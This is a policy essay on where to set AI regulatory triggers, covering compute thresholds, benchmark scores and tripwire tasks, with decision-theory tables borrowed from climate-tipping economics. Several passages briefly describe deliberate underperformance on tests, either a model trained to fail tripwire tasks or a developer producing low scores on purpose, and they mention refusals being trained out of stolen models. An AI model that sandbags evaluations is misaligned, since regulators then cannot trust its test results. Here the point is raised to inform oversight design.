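The most useful practice AI regulators could borrow is publishing the range of expert estimates before choosing a limit. A company or regulator would state the lowest and highest scores at which experts think serious harm becomes possible, and explain why it set the trigger where it did. Others could then dispute the evidence separately from the decision about how much risk to accept. The compute thresholds in current law do not work this way. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold helps to identify models that match the most advanced ones, but nobody derived it from an estimated danger point, so it resembles the Paris targets more than the 350 ppm boundary.

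That is a reason to describe the threshold honestly, but not to abandon it. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is not safe merely because it falls below the threshold. *Notes from the other existential risk* calls the popular reading of 1.5 °C "a cliff that wasn't there", and sees the same mistake in arguments over exactly when artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities, will arrive. The author suggests looking for preparations that work whichever forecast is right.

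AI thresholds can meet Kopp's condition for usefulness more easily than climate thresholds can. A developer that learns its next model may pass the danger point can delay the release, tighten security or stop training, and a rule can say in advance which of these it must do. The criticism still applies in full to a rule that only requires the developer to "reassess".

The warning from Abrams and colleagues about moving thresholds also applies to AI. Better algorithms, better tools and more computation during use can each make a model dangerous at a level of training compute that was harmless a few years earlier. A fixed compute threshold can therefore become too high, just as a fixed limit on deforestation can as the Amazon warms.

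Climate campaigners were also slow to accept that prevention needs to be backed up by adaptation. For years many of them treated adaptation as surrender, and *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls that Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness" in 1992. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems developers build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that societies should also work to reduce the harm those systems can do. The case is even stronger when capabilities jump suddenly, because a hospital that has already patched its network has some protection when a model's hacking score reaches 61 percent, whether or not any threshold worked.

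### AI research that speeds itself up

One process in AI does resemble a climate feedback. Better models help researchers to find better algorithms, which produce better models. A feedback of this kind can be weak or strong, and Abrams and colleagues measure the difference by the loop gain, *g*, the amount of further change that one unit of change produces on its way round the loop:

Δ*x*(*t* + 1) = *g* × Δ*x*(*t*)

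Suppose an improvement in algorithms is worth one month of ordinary progress, and the better model then helps researchers find *g* months' worth of further improvement, with the same ratio in each later round. If *g* is 0.5, the later rounds add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, for a total of two months. If *g* is 0.9, the total is ten months. In both cases the feedback amplifies progress, but each round adds less than the last and the total levels off. If *g* is 1.1, each round adds more than the last. The total passes 18 months after ten further rounds and keeps growing for as long as *g* stays above 1.

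A small rise in *g* from just below 1 to just above it would therefore change the outcome completely, as a small rise in temperature might for an ice sheet. Several things could raise *g*, including models doing a larger share of the research without help. Shortages of compute for experiments would hold it down, as would running out of easy ideas.

A process can count as tipping even if people can switch it off. Abrams and colleagues include the squeal of a microphone held too near its loudspeaker, which continues until somebody intervenes, and a collapsed power grid, which stays down until engineers repair it. Both count because neither system returns to its old state by itself. A company that halted its AI researchers would stop the loop, but it would still have the algorithms they had found.

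Börner and Dijkstra set a stricter condition, that the system must settle into a new regime lasting at least as long as the transition did. AI research that was still accelerating could not meet it, so their test could confirm the tipping only afterwards.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in pace, probably mostly because of AI's help. This is evidence that the loop exists, but it does not show whether *g* is above or below 1, because weak feedback can also double the pace for a while, and the estimate combines the effects of many rounds with the work of Anthropic's staff. To estimate *g*, a company would have to compare how much its models' help added in successive rounds of research, while allowing for changes in staff and compute. If the additions shrank from one round to the next, *g* would be below 1.

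## How far below an unknown danger point should a limit stand?

The planetary boundaries method puts a limit at the lower end of the range where danger might begin, without weighing the burden of that caution. A low AI trigger imposes duties on developers of many harmless models, while a high one may leave the first dangerous model without safeguards. If experts roughly agree on the probabilities, the regulator can weigh this burden against the risk with a short calculation. If they don't, the regulator also has to choose a rule for making decisions without agreed probabilities, and different rules can give very different triggers.

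### Balancing two costs

Let *x* be the trigger in powers of ten of training compute, so that *x* = 25 means 10^25 FLOP. Suppose that developers will train models of every size up to 10^28 FLOP. *F*(*x*) is the probability that the danger point lies below *x*, and *L* is the loss if a model passes the danger point without protection. Each power of ten that the rule covers costs *c* in testing, security and delay. The expected total cost is

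*L* × *F*(*x*) + *c* × (28 − *x*)

Raising the trigger slightly saves money at the rate *c* and adds expected losses at the rate *L* × *f*(*x*), where the density *f* is the rate at which *F* rises. At the best trigger the two rates are equal:

*f*(*x*) = *c* / *L*

A bell-shaped density equals this value twice, once on its rising side and once on its falling side. The best trigger is on the rising side, below the most likely location of the danger point. The trigger on the falling side also satisfies the equation, but it is worse than those slightly above or below it.

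Suppose experts' beliefs about the base-10 logarithm of the danger point, measured in FLOP, follow a normal distribution with a mean of 26.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The danger point then has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. These numbers are invented, so the closeness of some results to the EU's threshold is not evidence for or against that threshold.

| Loss divided by cost (*L*/*c*) | Best trigger | Compared with the central estimate | Chance that the danger point is lower still |
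|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^25.5 | one-tenth | 2% |
| 100 | 10^25.0 | one-thirtieth | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 10^24.7 | about one-seventieth | 0.01% |

For a normally distributed belief with standard deviation σ, the safety margin is σ√(2 ln(*L*/(*c*σ√(2π)))). The loss *L* has little influence because it is inside a logarithm and a square root. Two people whose estimates of the loss differ tenfold should choose triggers that differ only about threefold. The spread of the belief matters more. If *L*/*c* is 100, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the best trigger from 10^25.0 to 10^23.8, a factor of about 17.

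Sudden jumps affect the calculation by widening the spread of plausible danger points. If an ordinary increase in compute can bring a large leap in ability, experts have less reason to rule out a low danger point.

The direction of a mistake also matters a great deal. With *L*/*c* at 100 and the original standard deviation, setting the trigger too high by a factor of ten adds about 16*c* to the expected cost, compared with about 0.9*c* for setting it too low by the same factor.

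The calculation treats *c* as constant, but many more developers can afford a small training run than a large one. Each lower power of ten would therefore usually cost more to cover than the one above it, which is a reason to set the trigger somewhat higher than in the table. If the loss is less than about 2.4 times *c*, the cheapest policy is to have no trigger below 10^28.

### When every level is equally likely

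Experts may be willing to give a range for the danger point but not to say which part of it is most likely. If the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, each power of ten has a one-third chance of containing it, and raising the trigger by one power of ten always changes the expected cost by *L*/3 − *c*. The best trigger is therefore at the bottom of the range if *L* is more than three times *c*, and at the top if it is less. A loss of 10 times the cost gives the same trigger as a loss of 1,000 times the cost.

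This helps to explain why planetary boundaries are set at the lower end of their zones of uncertainty. When scientists treat every point in the zone as an equally plausible danger point and the possible loss is large, raising the limit adds more risk than it saves in cost. This result assumes that *c* is constant. If each further step down costs more than the last, the best limit may be inside the zone.

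Greater uncertainty does not always justify a lower limit. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, notes earlier work in which uncertainty about a threshold reduces precaution, depending on how the cost of control compares with the reduction in risk. The same can happen with the normal belief. With *L*/*c* at 10, the best trigger falls as the standard deviation grows to about 2.4 powers of ten, then starts to rise, because the probability is by then spread so thinly that lowering the trigger by another power of ten removes little risk.

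### What a safe step teaches

A regulator can revise the trigger as evidence comes in. If developers train unprotected models up to some level and no harm follows, the danger point is probably above that level. But this also makes each higher level more likely to be the danger point than before, so the next step can be riskier than the last.

The hazard rate, *f*(*x*)/(1 − *F*(*x*)), is the chance of crossing the danger point per unit of further increase, given that nobody has crossed it yet. The table gives the chance of crossing it in each half-power of ten, assuming every earlier step was safe.

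| Next step in training compute | Normal belief | Equal likelihood from 10^25 to 10^28 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 to 10^25.5 | 2% | 17% |
| 10^25.5 to 10^26 | 14% | 20% |
| 10^26 to 10^26.5 | 41% | 25% |
| 10^26.5 to 10^27 | 68% | 33% |
| 10^27 to 10^27.5 | 86% | 50% |

Under either of these beliefs, each doubling of compute without an accident makes the next one riskier, though a company may take its record as evidence that the next doubling is safe too. The company would have a better case if the danger point might not exist. If there is an even chance that it doesn't, and the normal belief holds otherwise, the risk per step peaks at about 23 percent between 10^26.5 and 10^27, then falls.

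*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) gives the stopping rule for cases where any harm appears at once. A planner should continue until the gain from going slightly further equals the hazard rate times the damage. In the notation used here, the hazard rate replaces the density in the basic rule and should equal *c*/*L*. The hazard rate and the density are almost the same low in the range, so the triggers barely change.

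The stopping rule leads to a different trigger once developers have gone past that level. Suppose they have already released unprotected models up to 10^26 FLOP without harm. Lowering the trigger to 10^25.5 would only cover levels known to be safe, and raising it above 10^26 would take on too much risk, so the best trigger is 10^26, where they stopped. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel first obtained this result in 1994. In AI, it holds only for a while, because better algorithms lower the amount of compute needed to reach the danger point.

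How large each step should be depends on whether the damage grows with the overshoot. Diekert considers a threshold where the damage is the same however far anyone goes past it. A safe step then reveals only that it was safe, not how near the threshold is, so splitting it into smaller steps has no benefit, and his decision-makers experiment at most once. If the damage does grow with the overshoot, repeated small steps can make sense. This is probably true of AI, since a model slightly beyond the danger point should do less harm than one far beyond it.

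In models of this kind, holding steady reveals nothing about where the danger point is. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025), for example, describes a resource whose user learns about the location of an unknown threshold only when reserves fall to a new low. An AI regulator is better placed because developers can still build models above the trigger, with protections in place, and test what those models can do. Nobody can safely test how the Atlantic circulation would respond to 3 °C of warming. This is a good argument for starting with a low trigger and raising it as protected models prove harmless, although it relies on tests that find what a model can really do.

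### The effect on carbon taxes

In *Watch Your Step*, the climate economists Lemoine and Traeger (2014) calculated how much an unknown threshold should change policy. They modeled a policymaker who learns where the threshold lies by watching how the climate responds in each period. In their simulation, the possibility of tipping raised the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grew over time, and lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5 °C.

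*The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature* (Wiskich, 2019) puts the increase in the near-term carbon tax at 25 to 40 percent. Wiskich assumes the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the current temperature and an upper bound, which he varies from 3 to 9 °C. Before the threshold is crossed, doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes 3 °C of warming. Afterward it causes 4, 5 or 6 °C, which Wiskich calculates increases damages by 80, 180 or 300 percent respectively.

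Those losses are serious but limited, and each further cut in emissions costs more than the last, so an equal-likelihood belief leads to a moderate tax increase instead of an immediate halt to warming. Later models with different assumptions give larger increases. A 2016 version by Lemoine and Traeger with several tipping points nearly doubled the current tax, and another group found increases of 50 to 200 percent, depending on the likelihood and severity of tipping.

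In Wiskich's model, damages increase more than thirtyfold after tipping. The best policy holds the temperature at its peak for a long period, because a temperature the world has already reached safely carries no new risk of tipping. Learning that nothing has tipped also lowers the tax. Both results depend on the assumption that the damage would be visible straight away.

### Harm that appears late

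Liski and Salanié drop that assumption. In their model, passing the threshold triggers a catastrophe after a random delay. They compare it to skating on thin ice, where the skater can still turn back after the first crack, and the damage when the ice breaks depends on how far away the shore is. Unlike a skater who hears the crack, their planner doesn't learn that the threshold has been passed until the catastrophe arrives.

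The "legacy of the past" is the probability that earlier steps have already triggered the catastrophe. It rises with each new step and falls as time passes without harm. Suppose developers take the step from 10^25.5 to 10^26 FLOP, which had a 14 percent chance of crossing the danger point under the normal belief. If the harm takes two years to appear on average, the chance that they have crossed it is still about 11 percent after six months without harm, 9 percent after a year and 6 percent after two. A developer that releases a new generation every six months would therefore take its next step with most of the risk from the last one unresolved.

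A delayed loss also counts for less today, which favours further experiment. Liski and Salanié multiply the damage by α/(α + ρ), where 1/α is the average delay and ρ is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a two-year average delay reduces the present value of the loss by only about 6 percent, while a thousand-year delay, as with an ice sheet, reduces it by 97 percent. Discounting therefore gives an AI regulator much less reason to gamble than it gives a climate planner.

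How a planner should react to a high legacy depends on whether pulling back still helps. If pulling back doesn't help, Liski and Salanié find that the best policy becomes less cautious, because the planner may as well enjoy the benefits before the loss arrives. If it does help, the best policy can be to retreat sharply, wait for confidence to recover, and then expand again. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, so pausing after an unusually large step makes sense for such models.

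*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that slow learning and a high risk of fast tipping favour early action. An AI capability that jumps in one model generation and does harm that takes years to surface is much closer to the second case.

### Extreme losses and fat tails

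All these calculations need a probability for events that nobody has observed. A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that people with limited data should expect fat tails. Even if the true distribution is normal, they have to estimate its spread from a finite number of observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate gives them a Student-t distribution, which looks much like the normal in the middle but gives far more weight to extremes.

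He estimated that if governments tightened policy only gradually, there was roughly a 5 percent chance of eventual warming above 10 °C and a 1 percent chance of warming above 20 °C. He called the figures "wildly uncertain". He argued that people learn mostly about the middle of a distribution from observations, while the choice of policy may depend on the worst outcomes.

*Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman, 2013) gives a simpler version. It uses a common measure of welfare in which preventing a catastrophe counts twice as much if the catastrophe would leave people half as much to consume. With a fat tail, each further halving of consumption eventually reduces the catastrophe's probability by much less than half, so worse catastrophes count for more and more. The amount worth paying to avoid one more tonne of carbon therefore has no upper limit, even though the probability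 keeps falling towards zero.

Weitzman calls this "dismal theorem" absurd if taken literally, since no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide. The tails may be thinner than the theorem assumes, the welfare formula may fail when consumption is close to zero, or the worst disasters may be very distant. The economist William Nordhaus notes that the theorem requires strong risk aversion as well as fat tails. But choosing a maximum loss does not solve the problem, because the recommended policy then depends heavily on that maximum. Weitzman still treats the theorem as a warning against leaving the tail out of an analysis.

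An AI trigger has the same problem when the belief about where the danger point lies has a fat tail. The table compares the normal belief with a Student-t belief that has the same centre and scale and three degrees of freedom. Experts would hold roughly this second belief if they had estimated the spread from a handful of past cases. The normal belief gives a 68 percent chance that the danger point is within half a power of ten of the centre, and the fat-tailed belief gives 61 percent.

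| Loss divided by cost (*L*/*c*) | Best trigger, normal belief | Best trigger, fat-tailed belief |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^25.5 | 10^25.4 |
| 100 | 10^25.0 | 10^24.1 |
| 1,000 | 10^24.7 | 10^22.1 |

The tails hardly matter for moderate losses, but for a loss 1,000 times the cost they lower the trigger by a factor of about 400, enough to cover a great many small research models. An expert survey is unlikely to settle which belief is right, because the two differ mainly in how much probability they give to cases that experts consider very unlikely.

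Evidence about which levels are safe can limit how far a large possible loss lowers the threshold. In Wiskich's model, even an infinite expected loss from tipping would justify only a finite tax, because a finite tax can stop the temperature from reaching new highs and so reduce the probability of tipping to zero. Similarly, if years of use and testing had shown that nothing trained with less than 10^24 FLOP can do serious harm, no estimated loss, however large, would justify a trigger below 10^24 FLOP. Regulators may therefore benefit more from research that establishes a safe floor than from a better central estimate of the danger point.

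### Choosing without agreed probabilities

If experts can't agree on the probabilities, a regulator can use a decision rule that doesn't need them. Under maximin, the regulator chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Under minimax regret, the regulator works out the most by which each option could fall short of the best choice available in the same circumstances. This is the option's maximum regret, and the regulator chooses the option for which it is smallest.

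Suppose the danger point is just above 10^23, just above 10^26, or above 10^28 FLOP, and passing it without protection causes a loss of six times *c*. Costs are in units of *c*.

| Trigger | Cost if danger starts above 10^23 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^28 | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10^26 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| None below 10^28 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

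Maximin gives a limit of 10^23, because the cost there is never above 5. Minimax regret gives 10^26, because a regulator who chose 10^23 would bear a cost of 5 unnecessarily if the danger turned out to lie beyond 10^28. If the loss is more than eight times *c*, both rules give 10^23.

Maximin depends entirely on the worst case that someone thinks to include. If we add a fourth possibility, that danger starts just above 10^21, and allow a trigger there with a loss of 7, every trigger has a worst-case loss of at least 7. Having no trigger has a worst-case loss of only 6, so adding a more dangerous possibility makes no trigger the maximin choice. The minimax regret choice is still 10^26 in this example, but it also depends on which possibilities and options are included.

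*Risk Management and Climate Change* (Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues, 2012) recommends robust decision-making when experts disagree about the probabilities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes one such method, in which analysts test each plan against many plausible futures rather than start from a best estimate. They find the conditions in which the plan fails and look for changes that would make it fail less often.

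A small version is possible with the two beliefs about the AI danger point. With *L*/*c* at 1,000, the expected costs, again in units of *c*, are:

| Trigger | Normal belief | Fat-tailed belief |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24.7 | 3.5 | 22 |
| 10^23.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 10^22.1 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

The 10^24.7 trigger is best if the normal belief is right, but it leads to very large losses if that belief is wrong. With a trigger at 10^23.5, losses are moderately above the minimum under either belief. People who disagree about the tails could accept that trigger without settling their argument.

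In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared such methods on a simulated lake, where pollution above an unknown level sets off a possibly irreversible growth of algae. They tried three robust approaches: giving up some expected performance to depend less on assumptions, looking for acceptable results across a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three favoured similar strategies. They conclude that robust strategies may be better than the calculated optimum when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different policies to choose from.

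If an AI regulator can choose only where to put a single trigger, robust analysis can do little more than find a compromise number. It has more to offer if the regulator can also vary which duties start at which level, or how quickly the trigger can move. The analyst still has to decide which futures are plausible, so the method makes disagreement over probabilities easier to see but doesn't remove it.

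### The precautionary principle and its costs

The precautionary principle is the best-known legal answer to this kind of uncertainty, but its versions differ widely. A weak version says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection. Strong versions require regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely, and put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* describes the critics' dilemma, in which weak versions seem trivial because nobody demands certainty before taking precautions, and strong ones seem incoherent because precautions can do harm too.

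Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes the best-known case against the strong version of the precautionary principle. He argues that regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do against terrorism, and that the principle might be useful as a kind of regulatory insurance. He objects that it directs attention to some risks and away from others.

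A low AI trigger would carry similar risks, such as delaying a model that helps hospitals find holes in their networks or slowing the development of a drug. Sunstein is right that a regulator has to count such harms. A rule that ignores them amounts to setting *c* at zero, which would put every model under the rule. But counting them need not paralyse the regulator, because they can go into *c* with the other costs. If they made *c* ten times larger, so that *L*/*c* fell from 100 to 10, the best trigger would rise from 10^25.0 to 10^25.5 under the normal belief. Under the fat-tailed belief it would rise much further, from 10^24.1 to 10^25.4.

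The objection is harder to answer if delay could itself lead to a catastrophe, for example by leaving a country defenceless against an attack that a better model would have stopped. Delaying and not delaying would then both risk an extreme loss, each with a disputed probability, and telling the regulator to avoid the worst case would not favour either.

Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein misdescribes the strong principle. He argues that it shifts the burden of proving safety to firms, which must research the risks of their products before harm occurs, and that it neither demands zero risk nor ignores trade-offs. His reply is convincing where firms can lift the default duties with evidence, but weaker where the default is a ban that no available evidence could lift. The EU's AI Act already has a mild version of this burden shift,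 since a developer above 10^25 FLOP has to argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

Shifting the burden also makes sense because developers know more than regulators about their own models. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2024) look for a formal basis for precaution when a hidden tipping point makes catastrophe more likely. If decision-makers can observe what earlier ones did, they can work out how much risk has built up and follow the best path. Liski and Salanié note that Guillouet and Martimort connect the precautionary principle with the case where past actions may be hidden. An AI regulator is often in that position, because it may not know how far companies have gone with unreleased models. A developer that wants a higher trigger could start by disclosing its unreleased models and their test results.

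## Should the trigger be compute, test scores or something else?

No single measure makes a good trigger when capabilities jump. Training compute is known early but is a poor guide to any particular skill, while tests for dangerous skills can't be run until there is a model to test. Regulators can partly solve this problem by using compute to trigger light duties early and test results to trigger more demanding ones.

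The trigger should use a measure whose value regulators can know before training ends, or protections will start late. The measure should rise with the danger, and a developer should not be able to lower it without reducing the danger. When a model's abilities jump, either the measure should jump too or the developer should already be required to check for the change.

### Compute as a first filter

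Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game as well as easy to calculate. With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute to avoid the rule gets a weaker and less dangerous model. But a developer may be able to lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more. At assumed rental prices, the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and those for 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. Thresholds at these levels therefore exempt most university groups and small start-ups. Fewer will be exempt over time, because the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

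Developers plan such runs carefully, so a compute threshold can require protections, above all security against theft, before the first day of training.

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude, easy-to-apply measure should trigger only light or provisional duties, while a more precise one can trigger burdensome duties. US environmental regulators work this way when they check whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before doing a full risk assessment.

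Their case is weakest on sudden jumps in capability. They expect any breakdown in the relation between compute and risk to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust. The threshold is still useful if a model above it jumps, because the developer must test the model and may find the jump. But developers don't have to test models below the threshold, so a jump in one of those could be missed.

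### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers, disputes both the link between training compute and capability and the link between capability and risk. It argues that cleaner data, fine-tuning, tools and better designs all raise capability with little or no extra training compute, and that risk also depends on other factors, such as the model's training data and where people use it.

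Its examples include Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters that outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Such comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they count parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on a little.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which is to select models for scrutiny, not to settle how dangerous they are. This is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, because their developers lose only the cost of notification and testing. But it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which are never selected for scrutiny.

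### How quickly a compute threshold ages

Better algorithms widen this gap every year. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, and a developer first achieves it with 10^26 FLOP.

| Years later | Compute needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The compute requirement falls to 10^25 after about two years and one month. Chips also get cheaper in that time, so by Heim and Koessler's figures the cost falls about twentyfold, from $70 million to $3.5 million. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss the cheaper copies almost from the start, and one fixed at 10^25 would miss them from the third year.

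The threefold figure is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That estimate predates reasoning models. If algorithmic progress is now two to three times as fast, as Cotra calculated for Anthropic, the tenfold fall takes between eight and 13 months.

A regulator could keep lowering the compute threshold, but each cut would bring in more small developers, many with harmless models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that an early draft of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, also covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have fixed the level of ability and let the compute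 vary. But developers would have had to predict their models' performance before training, which removes the certainty that makes compute attractive as a trigger.

### Compute that the count leaves out

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that reasoning models undermine regulation based on training compute. Regulators could once follow a few companies with enormous training runs and roughly predict what each run would produce. When a model improves by working longer on each answer, much of the relevant compute is used after training, and the EU's phrase about compute "used for its training" must be read very broadly to include it. Caputo also expects more companies to reach the frontier, which would make it harder for officials to know whom to watch. He recommends that regulators demand more transparency and monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms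 as well.

Pistillo and Villalobos examine several techniques that could become legal loopholes. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs, which gives it much of the stronger model's ability with far less compute of its own. Other techniques include heavy fine-tuning, enlarging an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, and using more compute when the model answers. They want regulators to add an allowance for the training compute that such methods save.

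Heim and Koessler, by contrast, would count only the first, large training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the total and recounting after every fine-tuning would be a heavy burden. Yet they accept that improvements after the main run can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would still be below the EU's threshold after another 1 percent, but it might perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

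Neither way of counting is satisfactory. A count that includes an allowance tracks ability better, but the saving varies by method and task, so developers and regulators would argue over each estimate. The simple count avoids those arguments but can miss a jump entirely.

### One score from four benchmarks

The EU's AI Act does not say how regulators should recognise the "high impact capabilities" that bring a model under its stricter duties. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) offer a method in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The method uses observational scaling laws, which combine results on many benchmarks into a few measures of ability.

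They collected the scores of 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has exam questions with ten possible answers, and GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a mathematics set, and HumanEval tests programming. They then found the weighted sum that best separates the models. To score a model, the regulator writes each benchmark result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by that benchmark's weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. The table shows this calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

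| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The products add up to 6.23, which gives GPT-4o a score of 0.98, or 0.99 before the weights are rounded. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example of a reference model, so any model scoring at least 0.99 would count as having high-impact capabilities. The regulator would choose the actual reference model, and by July 2025 Hobbhahn and colleagues thought a stronger one, such as OpenAI's o1, was more realistic.

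The results support Hooker's objection better than parameter counts do. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 0.52. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, trained on 18 trillion tokens, took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and scored 1.11. The EU's compute threshold therefore covers the Llama model but not the higher-scoring Qwen model.

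To save work, the proposal tests models in tiers:

1. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing.
2. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the cut-offs are 40 and 45 percent.
3. Only the models that remain take the other benchmarks and get an overall score. In the full proposal these include longer software and machine-learning tasks.

All these percentages are illustrative. Every six months the regulator would update the thresholds, the testing instructions and the set of benchmarks, and drop any saturated benchmarks. A benchmark counts as saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

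The formula was already close to saturation. A perfect model would score 4.90, and OpenAI's o3-mini had reached 3.11 by January 2025, with 97 percent on HumanEval and 95 percent on MATH-level-5. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might have saturated by that May. Leading models have since come close to the top of all four benchmarks, so the original formula could barely register a jump at the frontier today.

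The Act's standard rises as the best models improve, so updates could remove a model from the group even though it is still just as dangerous.

### How a general score misses a narrow jump

Suppose the developer in the break-in example has a model that scores 0.80 on the formula. A change in training then lifts its break-in score from 4 to 61 percent. The formula does not include the break-in test. If the new skill also raises the model's HumanEval result by five percentage points, the total rises by 1.98 × 0.05, or about 0.10, to 0.90. That is still below GPT-4o's score, so no duties begin.

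Hobbhahn and colleagues designed the score to measure general capability, not for this purpose, and they warn that a set of benchmarks can reveal only the kinds of ability it covers. The score would work better for a broad jump, such as the one that came with reasoning models, as long as models weren't already close to the maximum scores on the benchmarks.

Test scores also depend on the tester's effort and honesty. In one demonstration trial, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. A regulator that tested it the same way would have exempted one of the strongest models of its day. A developer could also produce a low score on purpose, by training the model to do badly or by putting little effort into the testing.

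Hobbhahn and colleagues think reputation would discourage this, since customers would take a low score to mean a poor product. They would also forbid training on the test questions and let the regulator's result override the developer's. The reputational argument is reasonable for mathematics but fails for dangerous skills, because a company loses no customers by reporting that its model is bad at designing pathogens. It also fails for models used only inside the company, since they have no customers.

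### Adding tests for particular dangers

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes adding a second trigger alongside the general score, based on tests for specific harms, namely cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, manipulation and loss of human control. Regulators could then flag a model with modest general ability that was unusually good at helping someone attack a network.

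Test scores track danger much better than compute does, but some tests are more developed than others. Vanschoren considers those for cyberattacks fairly mature and those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. Many safety tests also measure whether a model refuses a harmful request rather than whether it could carry the request out. Someone who steals the model can try to train the refusals away, so a trigger for security duties should depend on what the model can do without them.

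The proposal also weakens its second trigger to save money. Every model would take cheap tests of general ability, manipulation and loss of control. In most cases, only models that did well on general ability or raised a concern in the other two would take the tests for cyberattacks and weapons. Models intended for sensitive uses such as medicine would take them regardless. The model at 0.90 would probably stop at the first stage, so nobody would run the test on which it had jumped. Adding a short hacking test and a short biology test to the first stage would close most of this gap.

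### Tripwire tasks

A tripwire task is one that a model should be able to do before it can do the dangerous task. The regulatory duties begin when a model succeeds at the tripwire task. For the ten-step break-in test, a natural choice is completing three steps in a row. The table shows four generations of a hypothetical model, six months apart, that improves steadily at every step of the test.

| Generation | Accuracy per step | Three steps in a row | All ten steps |
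|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 37% | 4% |
| 2 | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 3 | 87% | 66% | 25% |
| 4 | 95% | 86% | 60% |

A trigger of 50 percent on the three-step task starts the duties with the second generation, a year before the model passes the danger point. The developer's trigger of 20 percent on the full test starts them six months later. The three-step trigger starts them earlier because it measures the part of the skill that grows smoothly.

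The tripwire gives no warning when the underlying skill jumps. In the invented history with a jump, accuracy per step stayed near 70 percent and then rose to 95 percent, so the three-step scores would have been 31, 34, 31, 37 and then 86 percent. The model would have crossed the tripwire and the danger point in the same test.

The dangerous task must also depend on the tripwire task. If a model can break into a network by a route that skips the three steps, it can become dangerous without triggering the tripwire. A developer who knows the exact task can also game it easily, because training a model to fail one exercise is simpler than making it worse at everything. Regulators would have to keep the tasks secret and change them often. But such tasks can be short enough to run on unfinished versions of a model during training.

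### Users and company size

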